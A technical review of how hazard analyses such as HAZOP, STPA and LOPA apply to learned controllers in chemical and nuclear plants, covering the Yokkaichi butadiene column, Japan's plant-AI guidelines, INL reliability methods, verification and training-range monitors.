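Few companies have described how they connected a learned controller to a working plant. The best-documented case is a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant in Japan, where Yokogawa ran its 35-day trial in 2022. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR at the time and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The companies' accounts describe their tests and safeguards in some detail but contain no HAZOP or STPA worksheet.

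### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons that boil at similar temperatures. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), a Yokogawa-sponsored article, explains that operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. PID loops and advanced control had not managed to do both. The learned controller now sets both valves directly.

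Yokogawa (2022) and Control Global describe a sequence of stages.

| Stage | What the team did | What the team checked |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Trained the controller by reinforcement learning on a model of the plant | Whether engineers could explain its moves and expected it to save energy |
| Past data | Compared the controller with operating records | Stability; its moves when problems had occurred |
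| Live plant, operators in between | For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand | Stability; product quality; whether veteran operators were satisfied |
| Live plant, autonomous | Let the controller move the valves within rule-based limits, with alarms and interlocks active | 35 days without a manual takeover or off-specification product |

This was a staged safety test, not a hazard analysis. Asking what the controller would have done during past problems is useful, but the records contain only problems the plant has already had. A HAZOP team would also ask about deviations that have never occurred there. The rule-based limits could have gaps too. Senczyszyn and colleagues make safety requirements the last step of an STPA, in which analysts derive them from the unsafe control actions they have found. The accounts of the column mention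 the limits but not the unsafe actions behind them, so an outsider cannot check whether a limit is missing.

If the controller made a recommendation every 15 minutes for six months, the operators reviewed about 17,500 of them. Even if none was dangerous, the rate of dangerous recommendations could still be as high as about 3 in 17,500, at 95% confidence. The controller makes about 35,000 moves a year, so that bound allows up to about six dangerous moves a year.

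Yokogawa (2023) later announced the controller's formal adoption after almost a year of further field testing. By 2026 it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Four years without a failure rule out failure rates above about 0.75 a year, whereas the first trial could rule out only rates above 31 a year. The new limit is still more than seven times the customary 0.1 a year for an ordinary loop. However, the calculation treats failures as random. The controller has handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C, so an error that recurred every summer would probably have appeared by now, but one that needs a rare fault might not have.

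The plant also replaced the controller with a more stable version in April 2022, after the 35-day trial, and its staff are developing another. Each new version starts with no operating record of its own.

The operators' experience would be relevant to an STPA team. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls several phone calls during the trial from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had the authority to stop it, at least on paper, but some felt they had to ask first. In an emergency, calling first would delay stopping it. Now that the operators are comfortable with the controller, they may instead leave it running when they should stop it.

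Plant staff said they were not worried because the plant has safety instrumentation and they can return to "normal DCS operation", which for this task means moving the two valves by hand about 96 times a day. Operators who have hardly done this for four years may do it less well, and they would probably have to do it after something unusual had happened. A review team could ask how often the operators practice.

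The column is easier to analyze than the example plant. Its two valves can each be too far closed, right or too far open, which gives 3² − 1 = 8 wrong combinations instead of 728. A HAZOP team could discuss them all in 80 minutes. Sakura's principle that the AI was "never the only safety barrier" is easier to check with two valves. Neither company has said in its published accounts of the project whether any of the eight combinations can defeat the interlocks, or how often the controller triggers the interlocks.

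### Japan's guidelines for plant AI

Japan comes closer to having a standard public record. *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) sets out how companies should assess machine learning in petroleum and chemical plants. According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the second edition clarified how this assessment relates to plant safety studies such as HAZOP and added seven worked examples.

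The council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) describes the systems, their machine learning components and the quality levels set for them. Several of the systems only diagnose equipment, such as one that predicts the wall thickness of pipes. Two optimize plant operation, one from Yokogawa and JSR and one from the refiner ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks. The first may or may not be the system for the butadiene column. Masataka Masutani of JSR and Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa, who both worked on the column, had served on the committee that wrote the guidelines, so the project team at least knew the guidelines well.

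These records are reliability assessments. Kawai, Onodera and colleagues explain in *Development of basic concept of quality management of the use of AI/ML* that the guidelines divide quality into three levels: quality in use, and the external and internal quality of the learned component. This suits a developer who has already been given a safety goal for the component. In the example plant, a HAZOP team would first have to find out that the trip depends on cooling water. Otherwise the assessment could show that the optimizer reliably meets a goal that doesn't include cooling water. Kawai and colleagues are adapting the guidelines to nuclear plants, with a simplified rating of how well the AI avoids risk.

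Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE, 2022) proposed a way to use the guidelines when companies submit AI safety technologies for evaluation. If a technology has not yet been tried in the field, applicants would check themselves against the guidelines' record form. For technologies with field data, NITE would look at the training data and error rates, but in principle it would leave checking the performance of commercial AI software to the manufacturer. That exclusion could matter more as suppliers such as Yokogawa sell learned controllers as standard functions, because a buyer may not have the supplier's test records or the six months of human review that ENEOS had.

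### Other chemical companies and refiners

Public descriptions of other projects contain less about safety. In *Applying Reinforcement Learning for Batch Trajectory Optimization in an Industrial Chemical Process*, Rendall, Ma and colleagues (2021) describe work with the chemical company Dow. They trained agents to choose the reaction conditions during a batch, with a reward based on profit and subject to process and safety constraints. They used two training models, one based on physical equations and the other a neural network that combined those equations' estimates with historical plant data. The agents' batches earned 3% more profit than the existing ones.

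The study evaluated performance in models, with no closed-loop operation on a plant. A HAZOP team would want to know how far the new batches lie from the historical ones. The more an agent changes the recipe to increase earnings, the less the plant data can confirm the model's predictions, including that the batch stays within the safety constraints.

ENEOS and Preferred Networks announced that a crude oil distillation unit began continuous autonomous operation under AI in January 2024. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* reports that the German company Evonik plans to work with Siemens on AI layered over existing control systems. Both sources describe projects rather than hazard analyses. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* cites a Yokogawa consultant who confirms that the Yokkaichi controller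 is still running. Nearly all public information about that controller comes from its supplier or its owner.

Participants at the IChemE roundtable of October 2024 were interested in HAZOPs with the AI developer present, which suggests that somebody had held one and that some hazard studies are unpublished. They noted that the UK had no regulatory framework for judging whether a machine learning system is safe for plant control. They mentioned ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but it does not specify which setpoints are dangerous.

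Roundtable participants were also concerned that few people know both AI and process control, partly because finance pays engineers with mathematical skills so well. A HAZOP of a learned controller needs someone who knows both. Participants also speculated that the strongest business case for AI control might be a smaller workforce. The same project could then add a new cause of deviations and remove some of the people who respond to alarms. In the example plant, if the remaining operator misses three alarms in ten instead of one, the estimated runaway frequency triples even if the optimizer never makes a mistake.

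### Nuclear methods that combine STPA with fault trees

Nuclear laboratories have published more complete hazard analyses, but these cover conventional digital control. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) describes HAZCADS (Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems), which Sandia National Laboratories developed in research sponsored by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). The analysts draw an STPA control structure and find the hazardous control actions. Separately, they build an ordinary fault tree of equipment failures. They then insert the control actions into the tree and solve it for cut sets, which are combinations of events sufficient to cause the accident.

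Williams and Clark tried this on an invented but representative feedwater system, which supplies water to a nuclear plant's two steam generators. The accident they considered was the loss of both generators.

| Contents of the cut set | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failures only | 36 | 14% |
| Equipment failures and hazardous control actions | 120 | 47% |
| Hazardous control actions only | 100 | 39% |
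| Total | 256 | 100% |

Most of the increase from 36 to 256 cut sets may come from multiplying combinations rather than from new knowledge. The counts fit a tree in which each of two generators can be lost through any of 6 equipment failures or 10 hazardous control actions. That gives 6² = 36 cut sets with equipment failures only, 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 mixed ones and 10² = 100 with control actions only. On this reading, the analysts added only 10 items per generator. The result is still useful, since 8 of the 18 digital components appeared in no cut set and therefore need less protection.

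HAZCADS suits a neural network in one respect, because hazardous control actions enter the fault tree as undeveloped events, whose causes the analysts have not yet worked out. For the example plant, "optimizer writes high feed, high temperature and low water" could go into a fault tree for a runaway. Combined with "operators do not respond to the alarm", it would form a cut set with no equipment failures, because the trip itself lacks water.

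If one learned optimizer wrote the water-level setpoints for both steam generators, a single error could cause the loss of both. A fault tree that treats the two sides separately would show that loss as requiring two events, which makes it look less likely than it is.

*Redundancy-guided System-theoretic Hazard and Reliability Analysis* (Bao, Shorthill and Zhang, 2020), from Idaho National Laboratory, presents RESHA, a method that addresses shared errors more directly. Nuclear protection systems have several parallel channels so that one failure cannot disable them, but the same software error can occur in every channel. Analysts using RESHA therefore draw the control structure in layers that follow the redundancy, then add individual and shared software failures to the fault tree. The paper applies RESHA to a digital reactor trip system and to the system that starts a reactor's emergency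 equipment. It includes example unsafe control actions and a list of single points of failure.

If the company installed a standby computer with a copy of the optimizer in the example plant, the method would show that the standby gives less protection than it appears to. The copy protects against a broken computer, but it has the same weights and would write the same wrong setpoints. A second network that engineers trained separately would be somewhat more independent, unless they used the same simulator without trips.

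Neither HAZCADS nor RESHA produces a probability. This is a problem for American nuclear plants because a company that wants to change its license has to show that the change does not significantly increase the probability of an accident. In *Root Cause Correlation Analysis of Software Failures via Orthogonal Defect Classification*, Chen, Bao and Shorthill (2024) tried to supply the missing probabilities using 4,096 defect reports from three database programs. A language model sorted 3,526 of them by STPA's types of unsafe control action.

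| Type of unsafe control action | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | 1,673 | 47% |
| Given | 1,253 | 36% |
| Wrong time or order | 419 | 12% |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | 181 | 5% |

The method links types of programming defect to types of unsafe action to estimate how often each action will occur. Chen, Bao and Shorthill assume that this link does not depend on what the software does, which is a strong assumption when applying it from database software to reactor software. The method is even less suited to a neural network, because most of the defects concern algorithms, checks and assignments in written code. An optimizer could cut the water after a trip without containing any such defect.

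INL's BAHAMAS method, which Bao and colleagues also describe, is a better starting point. It estimates software failure probabilities from the chance that people make mistakes during development, such as leaving trips out of the simulator's scenarios, and that reviewers miss them. But a network can also learn something dangerous when everyone has done their tasks correctly, and the method would have no task to attribute that error to.

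### Scoring a prediction by its closeness to the training data

INL took up machine learning in 2024 with *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which includes a method called Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation (DARE). DARE needs no access to a network's weights. It compares each new pair of input and network output with the training examples, and rejects the output if too few examples are nearby. The corresponding journal article is *Evaluating the reliability of machine-learning-based predictions*.

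The score is

r = Q · (K₁ + … + K_N)/N, with K = 0.2^(2D) and D = √(Σᵢ (dᵢ/ℓᵢ)²).

Q is the network's accuracy on its training data, and N is the number of nearby training examples the method uses. For each example, dᵢ is the difference in variable i between the example and the new case. The engineers choose the interpolation length ℓᵢ to reflect how far they trust the network between training points in that variable. K is 1 if the case matches an example exactly, and 0.2 if it is half an interpolation length away in one variable.

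The test system was a simulation of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho. Shorthill and colleagues simulated accidents in which one of the two coolant pumps slows down and the other speeds up to compensate. A neural network used the coolant flow through the core and the coolant temperature above it to predict the peak temperature at the center of the fuel, which is hard to measure directly with sensors. The prediction was meant to help operators choose their actions, so the network was not a controller. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10 °C of the simulated value.

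Shorthill and colleagues used the three nearest training examples, interpolation lengths of 20 °C and 20 kg/s, and a minimum score of 0.5, with Q set to 1. The formula is stricter than their description of that threshold as within half an interpolation length. If only the coolant temperature differs, the score falls to 0.5 at a difference of about 4.3 °C, roughly a fifth of the length. A reading 3 °C from its three nearest examples scores 0.62 and passes.

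Comparing the output as well as the inputs with the training data helps to catch some errors that look normal from the inputs alone. Suppose the training data cover the combination of a 350 kg/s flow and a 520 °C coolant temperature well, but never with a fuel temperature of 690 °C. If the network predicts that fuel temperature for those inputs, the score drops to 0.

The network trained on 125 simulated accidents. Each of three test sets contained 255 more, with 510,000 predictions in total per set.

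| Test set | Correct predictions | Correct but rejected | Wrong predictions | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 429,870 | 46,227 (11%) | 80,130 | 0 |
| Hotter fuel | 401,410 | 240,333 (60%) | 108,590 | 0 |
| Colder fuel | 388,805 | 178,829 (46%) | 121,195 | 0 |

The row for hotter fuel differs from the published one. Shorthill and colleagues count all 348,923 rejected predictions as correct, which gives a rejection rate of 68%, but their results without the filter include 108,590 wrong predictions in the same set. The filter accepted none of these, so they must be among the rejected predictions.

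No wrong prediction passed in any set, which is a good result. Successive predictions within one accident are nearly the same, though, so the 765 accidents are a better measure of the sample size than the 1.5 million predictions. With no failures among them, up to 0.4% of such accidents could still contain an accepted wrong prediction, at 95% confidence. The result also depends on the chosen lengths. When Shorthill and colleagues optimized the lengths on the training data, they got 26.8 kg/s and 22.8 °C for the two inputs, and about 500 wrong predictions passed in the set most similar to the training data. They recommend choosing lengths with a margin instead.

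They then made the coolant temperature sensor drift upward by 0.1 °C per second during a simulated accident. The filter accepted 315 of 2,001 predictions, all correct. It rejected all 1,310 wrong predictions, but also 376 correct ones. The prediction was therefore unavailable for 84% of the accident, which lasted about 200 seconds and is when operators would most want it.

Real sensors usually drift far more slowly. The speed does not affect the score, which depends only on the present reading, but an operator might notice a sensor climbing 20 °C in three minutes, while a drift of one degree a month could look like normal variation. The filter responds only when the readings no longer resemble the training data. If a drifted reading matches another condition from training, the score stays high.

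In the example plant, the method would catch one of the optimizer's errors and miss another. Zero feed with a hot reactor, as after a trip, never occurred in training, so the score would be close to 0 and the DCS could take over with full cooling water. But the optimizer learned in training to cut cooling water to save pumping energy and did so thousands of times, so that error would score close to 1. Closeness to the training data is evidence of correctness only if the training examples have correct answers. The EBR-II network was trained to match simulated temperatures, whereas the optimizer was trained on a reward that left out spare cooling.

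The number of variables is another obstacle. If each variable differs from a training example by 5% of its interpolation length, the three variables of the EBR-II test give K = 0.76, which passes. The optimizer has 46 variables (40 inputs and six outputs), and the same differences give K = 0.34, which fails. Engineers would have to increase the interpolation lengths or compare fewer variables, and either change could let errors go undetected.

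The score should not be used as a probability in a LOPA either. In the test with hotter fuel, 69% of the predictions that scored below 0.5 were correct. Shorthill and colleagues derive a conventional reliability formula, R = Q · e^(−(1−r)u) after u predictions, but advise caution in using it. With Q = 1 and a score r of 0.9 every time, the formula gives a reliability of 37% after ten predictions, which would be ten minutes of operation for the optimizer.

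### Confining a learned controller

INL has also considered whether a network should control a reactor at all. In *Can We Use Machine Learning to Control Nuclear Power Plants?*, Farber (2023) notes that regulators look for deterministic, simple, explainable and verifiable control systems. Farber suggests leaving direct control to conventional methods and using machine learning in a supervisory layer above them, which should carry less risk.

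The example plant's optimizer is already in that position, but it can set six loops wrong at once and weaken the trip. The Yokkaichi controller moves valves directly, but only two of them. The number of outputs, and how the safeguards depend on them, may matter more than the layer at which the controller acts.

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), who works on the Halden project, an international nuclear safety research program in Norway, makes confinement the main condition. If a learned controller has limited inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for its intended use. The NRC defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. In Bye's view, engineers can answer the first two for a simple controller by confining and testing it, and back-up safety systems handle the consequences.

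Bye's example, from a 2024 talk by Elbert van der Bijl, is a learned agent that controls the level in a tank at a chemical plant. The agent worked perfectly after training. Van der Bijl appears as a presenter from Yokogawa Corporation of America in *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations* (2023), so the evidence in the nuclear literature comes from the same supplier. The tank may be the Yokkaichi column.

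The paper is a discussion with no worked hazard analysis. Bye warns about hidden links to other parts of the plant but does not explain how to tell whether a system is confined. The optimizer's control of the cooling water, which the trip depends on, is such a link. An analyst would have to trace where each output goes, including to the safeguards, before relying on Bye's answer to the third question.

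Regulators have begun to discuss the subject. According to Bye, a session at the NRC's March 2026 conference presented the idea that AI redefines operational boundaries. Bye disagrees and wants engineers to define the boundaries first, then set requirements for each according to its risk. The session does not represent a regulatory position, and the NRC's STPA trials covered existing nuclear systems rather than learned controllers.

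### Energy and water systems

Published hazard analyses of learned control in power grids, data-center cooling, boilers, wind farms and water networks are hard to find, though companies may well have done some privately. Published studies tend to include either a learned controller or a hazard analysis, but not both. For example, the factory heating network has a learned controller and a rule-based fallback, while the HAZOP of dam spillway gates covers conventional control.

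A HAZOP team studying the heating network would ask whether the learned controller and its fallback read the same storage-temperature sensor. If they do, one stuck sensor could give both a wrong temperature, as with the fired heater's shared transmitter. Months of operation would not reveal this unless the sensor happened to stick.

### What is public

| Method | System | Who did it | Learned controller? | Public worksheets |
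|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged safety test | Butadiene column | JSR, now ENEOS Materials, and Yokogawa | Yes | None |
| Reliability assessment under Japan's guidelines | Seven plant AI systems | Developers and plant companies | Two cases optimize operation | Assessment records, not hazard worksheets |
| Optimization in models | Batch process | Rendall and colleagues, with Dow | Yes, in simulation | None |
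| HAZCADS | Invented feedwater system | Williams and Clark, Sandia | No | Control structure and totals |
| RESHA | Reactor trip and emergency systems | Bao and colleagues, INL | No | Example unsafe control actions and cut sets |
| DARE | Simulated EBR-II | Shorthill and colleagues, INL | No, a learned predictor | Test results only |

None of these is a public HAZOP or STPA of a learned controller on an operating plant. Chambers's sample worksheets for a factory vehicle are closer in method, but they are conceptual. Plant owners may still do such analyses without publishing them. They seldom publish hazard studies even of conventional controllers, because the worksheets describe the plant's weak points.

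Without revealing those details, an owner could still publish some figures, such as how often the rule-based limits changed the controller's output and how often operators switched the controller off. Four years of such counts from the Yokkaichi column would help other engineers choose a failure frequency for their own LOPA.

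## How complete a hazard analysis of a learned controller can be

A hazard analysis can be complete in the sense that it identifies every deviation, every cause or every triggering condition. A triggering condition is a set of circumstances in which a cause takes effect. In the example plant, "cooling-water supply too low" is a deviation, "the optimizer writes a setpoint that is too low" is a cause, and "the water is warm while the condenser is fouled" is a triggering condition.

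HAZOP teams have rarely needed to know which conditions trigger a failure, because random failures such as a stuck valve have customary rates, and engineers can look for the triggers of a program's failures in its code.

### What the methods claim

| Method | Every deviation | Every cause | Every triggering condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Single deviations in the parameters the team chose | No | No |
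| CHAZOP | No agreed list to check against | No | No |
| STPA | The ways in which a listed command can be unsafe | Only a relative claim: every scenario that older methods found | No |

HAZOP comes closest to naming every deviation because the team applies each guideword to each parameter, but its main gap is combinations of deviations. *Visual Hazop*, in The Chemical Engineer, cites HSE reports on this weakness, one of which concludes that HAZOP cannot identify hazards caused by two or more separate deviations. On causes, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) write in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* that HAZOP does not guarantee completeness, and they call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment.

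Leveson and Thomas make the strongest claim of completeness, but their proof covers only STPA's four types of unsafe control action, not the contexts in which an action is unsafe. Rebstock's *Hazard Analysis* (2022), a report for the NRC, describes methods like STPA as a formal way of generating questions. Nobody can guarantee that the questions are complete or that the answers are correct.

Taylor (1981) set a more modest standard in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*. Analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. Taylor examined this standard during the construction and operation of a chemical plant. A team can meet it for the learned optimizer by entering "optimizer error under unknown conditions" as a cause, which records the gap without filling it.

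### HAZOP and STPA on the same system

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson considers Jamal and colleagues' 2022 fertilizer-plant study the most useful comparison of the two methods so far. Both teams had only the design information available before start-up. The researchers judged the results against the corrective actions the plant took after its hydrogen fire.

Both teams found ordinary problems such as a blocked or failed valve. Leveson lists eleven kinds of weakness that the HAZOP did not adequately consider, including missing feedback, conflicting commands from two controllers, and a trip that works in every case but one. The example plant has all three. The account includes nothing that the HAZOP found and the STPA missed. In Rodríguez and Díaz's vaporizer study, by contrast, only the HAZOP identified water in the oil.

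The way the plant was selected limits what the study can show. If the HAZOP had caught the missing valve shutoff, there would probably have been no fire and no corrective actions to compare with. The study is therefore good evidence that STPA can find something a competent HAZOP team misses, but it cannot show how often this happens, or how often a HAZOP finds something STPA misses.

Leveson also criticizes the other published comparisons because their HAZOP teams were usually experts, their STPA teams were often new to the method, and many of the systems were very simple. These conditions would bias the results toward HAZOP. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) compares the methods on a more automated system, but none of these comparisons covers a process plant with a learned controller.

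The evidence on working time is mixed. Analysts spent less time on STPA than on HAZOP at the fertilizer plant, but the HAZOP team also did a LOPA-style analysis. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used STPA, fault trees, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists how each component can fail and what would follow. The students found software safety requirements most effectively with STPA, but it took them the longest. The experiment did not include HAZOP, and the students had learned all three methods in tutorials.

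*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) extends STPA to systems that change their own behavior during operation, and proposes an experiment in which one group uses the original method and another uses the extended one. Such an experiment would give stronger evidence, but the paper acknowledges that these studies are difficult in practice, so whether the extended method finds more is still an open question.

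### Missed scenarios and repeated studies

Accidents also provide evidence of how complete hazard analyses are. Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, notes that accidents still occur despite the many studies companies have done since OSHA issued its process safety standard in 1992. An accident does not prove that the team missed the scenario, because the team may have recorded it and a safeguard may then have failed.

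Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, used investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board to show how misapplied studies leave hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". An undetected hazard is missing from the worksheet, while an unappreciated one has a row but was underestimated by the team. AIChE (2025) starts its list of ten common oversights with an example in which teams write "potential overpressurization" without working out what the overpressure would do.

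The explosion at Moerdijk shows how a cause can go undetected. According to Leveson, everyone involved believed that the catalyst would not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactor. Tests had once confirmed this, but nobody repeated them as the catalyst's composition changed over the years. Similar incidents had happened at other Shell plants. A team using guidewords could easily have come up with "more temperature" for that reactor, but a team that thought a runaway was impossible would have had no reason to look for this cause. A learned optimizer can fail in a similar way when the plant changes after training.

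Primatech attributes incomplete studies to limits of the methods, how team members behave in sessions, and poor quality control. Better teams and checks would help with the last two, but they would not make a network's triggering conditions easier to list.

Companies tend to repeat a HAZOP about every five years, according to Pasman and Rogers, because equipment and operations change. A repeat could also measure completeness if a second team worked without seeing the first worksheet. Suppose one team finds 40 serious scenarios, the other finds 35, and 28 appear on both lists. The second team found 28 of the first team's 40, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all serious scenarios, the total is 35 / 0.7 = 50. The two teams together found 47, so about three remain unfound.

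This estimate assumes that the teams miss things independently. If both rely on a simulator that omits the light gas, both will miss it, and the estimate will be too low. Published counts from paired studies are hard to find. Even for computer-aided HAZOP tools, Pasman and Rogers report that nobody had organized a round-robin, in which everyone analyzes the same case.

Retraining makes the five-year HAZOP cycle less useful. It can change how an optimizer behaves without changing any pipe, valve or drawing, so a repeat HAZOP could produce the same worksheet as before.

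### A York survey of chemical engineers

Completeness also depends on whether the analysis team understands the controller. Jogia, Alexander and Garnett (2023) surveyed chemical and process engineers through LinkedIn groups for their paper *Ambiguous terminology for advanced control systems can impact the perception of risk*.

The survey gave participants a description of advanced control and asked whether it differed from "digitalisation and automation". Participants then picked two descriptions of each term from the same list. Of 54 respondents, 24 completed the survey, and 17 of these (71%) saw a difference, though they agreed little on what the difference was. About 41% associated advanced control with increased safety awareness, compared with 16% for digitalisation and automation. Jogia and colleagues suspect that the wording shapes how people judge risk.

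The survey had 24 self-selected participants, so 41% and 16% are about ten people and four. More importantly, no participant looked for hazards. The survey shows that engineers who may buy these systems do not share a vocabulary, and Jogia and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on safety is difficult to quantify.

One proposed definition of an advanced control system is a system in which a human neither has the final say nor can see the decisions being made. The example plant's optimizer does not quite fit, because operators can switch it off. A high-temperature trip does not fit either, because although humans don't have the final say, anyone can look up its limit. For a hazard analysis, whether humans can see the decisions matters more than whether they have the final say.

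Jogia, Alexander and Garnett (2024) argue in *Skills and expertise required by chemical engineers to adopt new technologies* that hazards are harder to identify "where decision-making cannot be seen", that experienced people are leaving the industry, and that replacing them takes many years. They also point out that little research exists on whether current tools find the hazards of new technology, but they do not test this themselves.

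Researchers could test whether teams miss more faults when they analyze a learned controller than when they analyze a conventional one. They could train an optimizer with ten known faults, write a conventional program with the same ten, and give each version to half of the teams. Because they would know all the faults in advance, they could count how many each team missed.

### Simulation tests

A team cannot list the triggering conditions for 40 inputs, so it has to look for them by other means. Random testing has the advantage that the bound used earlier, a violation rate below about 3/n after n samples without a violation, is the same whether the network reads four measurements or 40.

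With 525,600 decisions a year and errors that last one minute, supporting the customary 0.1 errors a year takes

3 × 525,600 / 0.1 ≈ 16 million samples

without a violation. At a million evaluations a second, the network alone can process these in 16 seconds. But each sample represents a minute of plant operation, so the total is the same 30 years that operating experience would take. If errors last for hours, far fewer samples are enough, but they still have to include conditions that the plant meets once in ten years, at the right frequency. Few plants have records long enough to supply that frequency. A simulator can therefore run the tests very quickly without providing the evidence that they match the plant.

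Random tests also find simple triggers much more easily than complicated ones. Suppose an error needs several independent conditions at once, each present 10% of the time. Sixteen million samples would contain about 160 cases of an error that needs five conditions, but probably none of an error that needs eight. The plant would meet the eight-condition error for about one minute every 190 years. This is reassuring only if the conditions are independent. A storm that cools the water, disturbs the power supply and keeps operators busy could cause several of them at once.

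To search for errors, engineers can also use the weights to calculate how the margin, water − 0.94 × feed, responds to a small change in each of the 40 readings. They then move the readings in the direction that shrinks the margin and repeat. This can find an eight-condition error that random tests would miss, but it may also arrive at readings that no real plant could produce, and failing to find an error does not prove that there are none.

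### Formal verification

Formal verification aims to prove a property for every input in a region, including combinations nobody thought of. It is the only one of these methods that could rule out unknown triggering conditions. The simplest version calculates upper and lower bounds for each unit of the network, layer by layer, until it has bounds on the setpoints.

Such a proof can fail even when the network is safe. Suppose the optimizer sets the feed to 100 + h and the water to 95 + h, both in percent, where h is the output of one unit, between 0 and 10. The margin is 1 + 0.06h, so the network always satisfies the condition. But if the software bounds the two setpoints separately, it has to allow for 95% water with 110% feed, which needs 103.4% water, so the proof fails. More precise methods track the shared h but need more computation.

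Verifying the network together with the plant is harder, because each setpoint changes the next measurements. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, consider a linear plant model, a neural network and a block of bounded uncertainty, which can represent time delays or errors in the model. They compare two runs of the same system and look for a number γ such that

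Σ‖e − e′‖² ≤ γ Σ‖d − d′‖² + χ(x₀, x₀′).

Here d and d′ are the disturbances in the two runs, and e and e′ are the outputs of interest, such as temperature errors. The last term depends only on the starting states. A small γ means a small difference in disturbances cannot lead to a large difference in outputs.

Existing methods either analyze every unit, which takes a great deal of computation for large networks, or replace the whole network with a single number, its greatest sensitivity. The second is fast but crude. In the steam example, an extra tonne per hour heats the column base by 4 °C, so a network passes the second method's test only if it changes the steam by less than 0.25 t/h per degree. A network that corrects the full error must change it by exactly 0.25 t/h per degree, so it fails, although the loop would remain stable at several times that sensitivity.

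In a method by Wang, Seiler and colleagues, the size of the final check on the control loop depends on the widths of the network's last two layers, not on its depth. If the optimizer had ten layers of 256 units, followed by a linear output layer that becomes part of the plant model, the check would involve 512 units instead of all 2,560. The method achieved state-of-the-art bounds in numerical experiments on large networks.

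For the example plant, the linear model would be a bigger obstacle than the number of inputs. The reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C, so a straight line fitted at the normal temperature predicts 1.35 times the normal heat at 5 °C above normal, when the true figure is 1.41. At 10 °C above normal, it predicts 1.69 instead of 2. The uncertainty block can cover small gaps like the first, but the proof becomes harder to obtain as the gap grows. Start-up and the period after a trip need separate models.

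The property also does not guarantee safety. Two runs can converge on each other while the plant settles at a water supply of 80%, which leaves too little spare cooling for the trip. Wang, Seiler and colleagues give a counterexample in which runs converge on each other without settling at any fixed point. A team would have to prove water ≥ 0.94 × feed separately, and no proof about cooling water would reveal the light gas.

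### Monitoring for departure from the training range

A monitor compares current readings with the training data, and the DCS takes over when they differ too much. This does not require the team to know the triggering conditions in advance.

The simplest monitor checks each reading against its own range. If each of the 40 readings is outside its range 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is outside its range 1 − 0.999⁴⁰ = 3.9% of the time, or about 56 minutes a day. The monitor would also miss unusual combinations of readings that are each within range.

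A better one measures a combined distance,

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of readings, μ their averages in training, and Σ a table of how they vary together. Suppose that in training, warm water nearly always came with a clean condenser, so that water temperature and a measure of fouling have a correlation of −0.9. If both readings are now 1.5 standard deviations above average, neither is remarkable, but for these two readings alone D² is 45, when the average is 2.

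With all 40 readings, D² averages 40 and, if the readings are normally distributed, exceeds about 73 once in a thousand samples. The unusual pair brings D² to about 83, so the monitor reacts. If the pair contributed 25 instead of 45, D² would be about 63 and the monitor would not react, although a monitor watching only those two readings would. Engineers can reduce this problem by monitoring related readings in small groups, but they have to choose the groups.

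Like INL's closeness score, this monitor cannot detect an error that the optimizer learned within its training range, such as cutting the water to save energy. Leveson proposes monitoring the assumptions behind the hazard analysis instead. At Moerdijk, this would have meant tracking changes in the catalyst. In the example plant, engineers could check every month whether the jacket can still remove 1.5 times the normal heat.

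Pasman and Rogers want plants to learn from near misses and upsets, because these reveal scenarios that the HAZOP overlooked. They also report that operators usually have no insight into the HAZOP results for their own plant. With the HAZOP worksheet, operators could tell which of the monitor's alarms it already covered and which needed a new row.

### Good enough to place safeguards

Many engineers would object that the triggering conditions don't matter, because a hazard analysis only has to show where to put limits, alarms and trips, which work whatever caused the dangerous setpoint. Rebstock gives this view some support. Analyses that start from what a system needs to succeed, and then identify what could interfere, depend less on listing every possible failure.

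The LOPA shows that the view is partly right. With the alarm and a trip that fails one time in 100, a target of one runaway in 10,000 years allows 0.1 demands a year, and the failed temperature loop uses all of that. If the company installs a trip that fails one time in 1,000, the allowance rises to one demand a year, leaving 0.9 for the optimizer. A little over three years without an error would support that figure, so a record like the one at Yokkaichi would be long enough, at least for random errors. So the company can, in effect, buy a better trip instead of learning more about the network.

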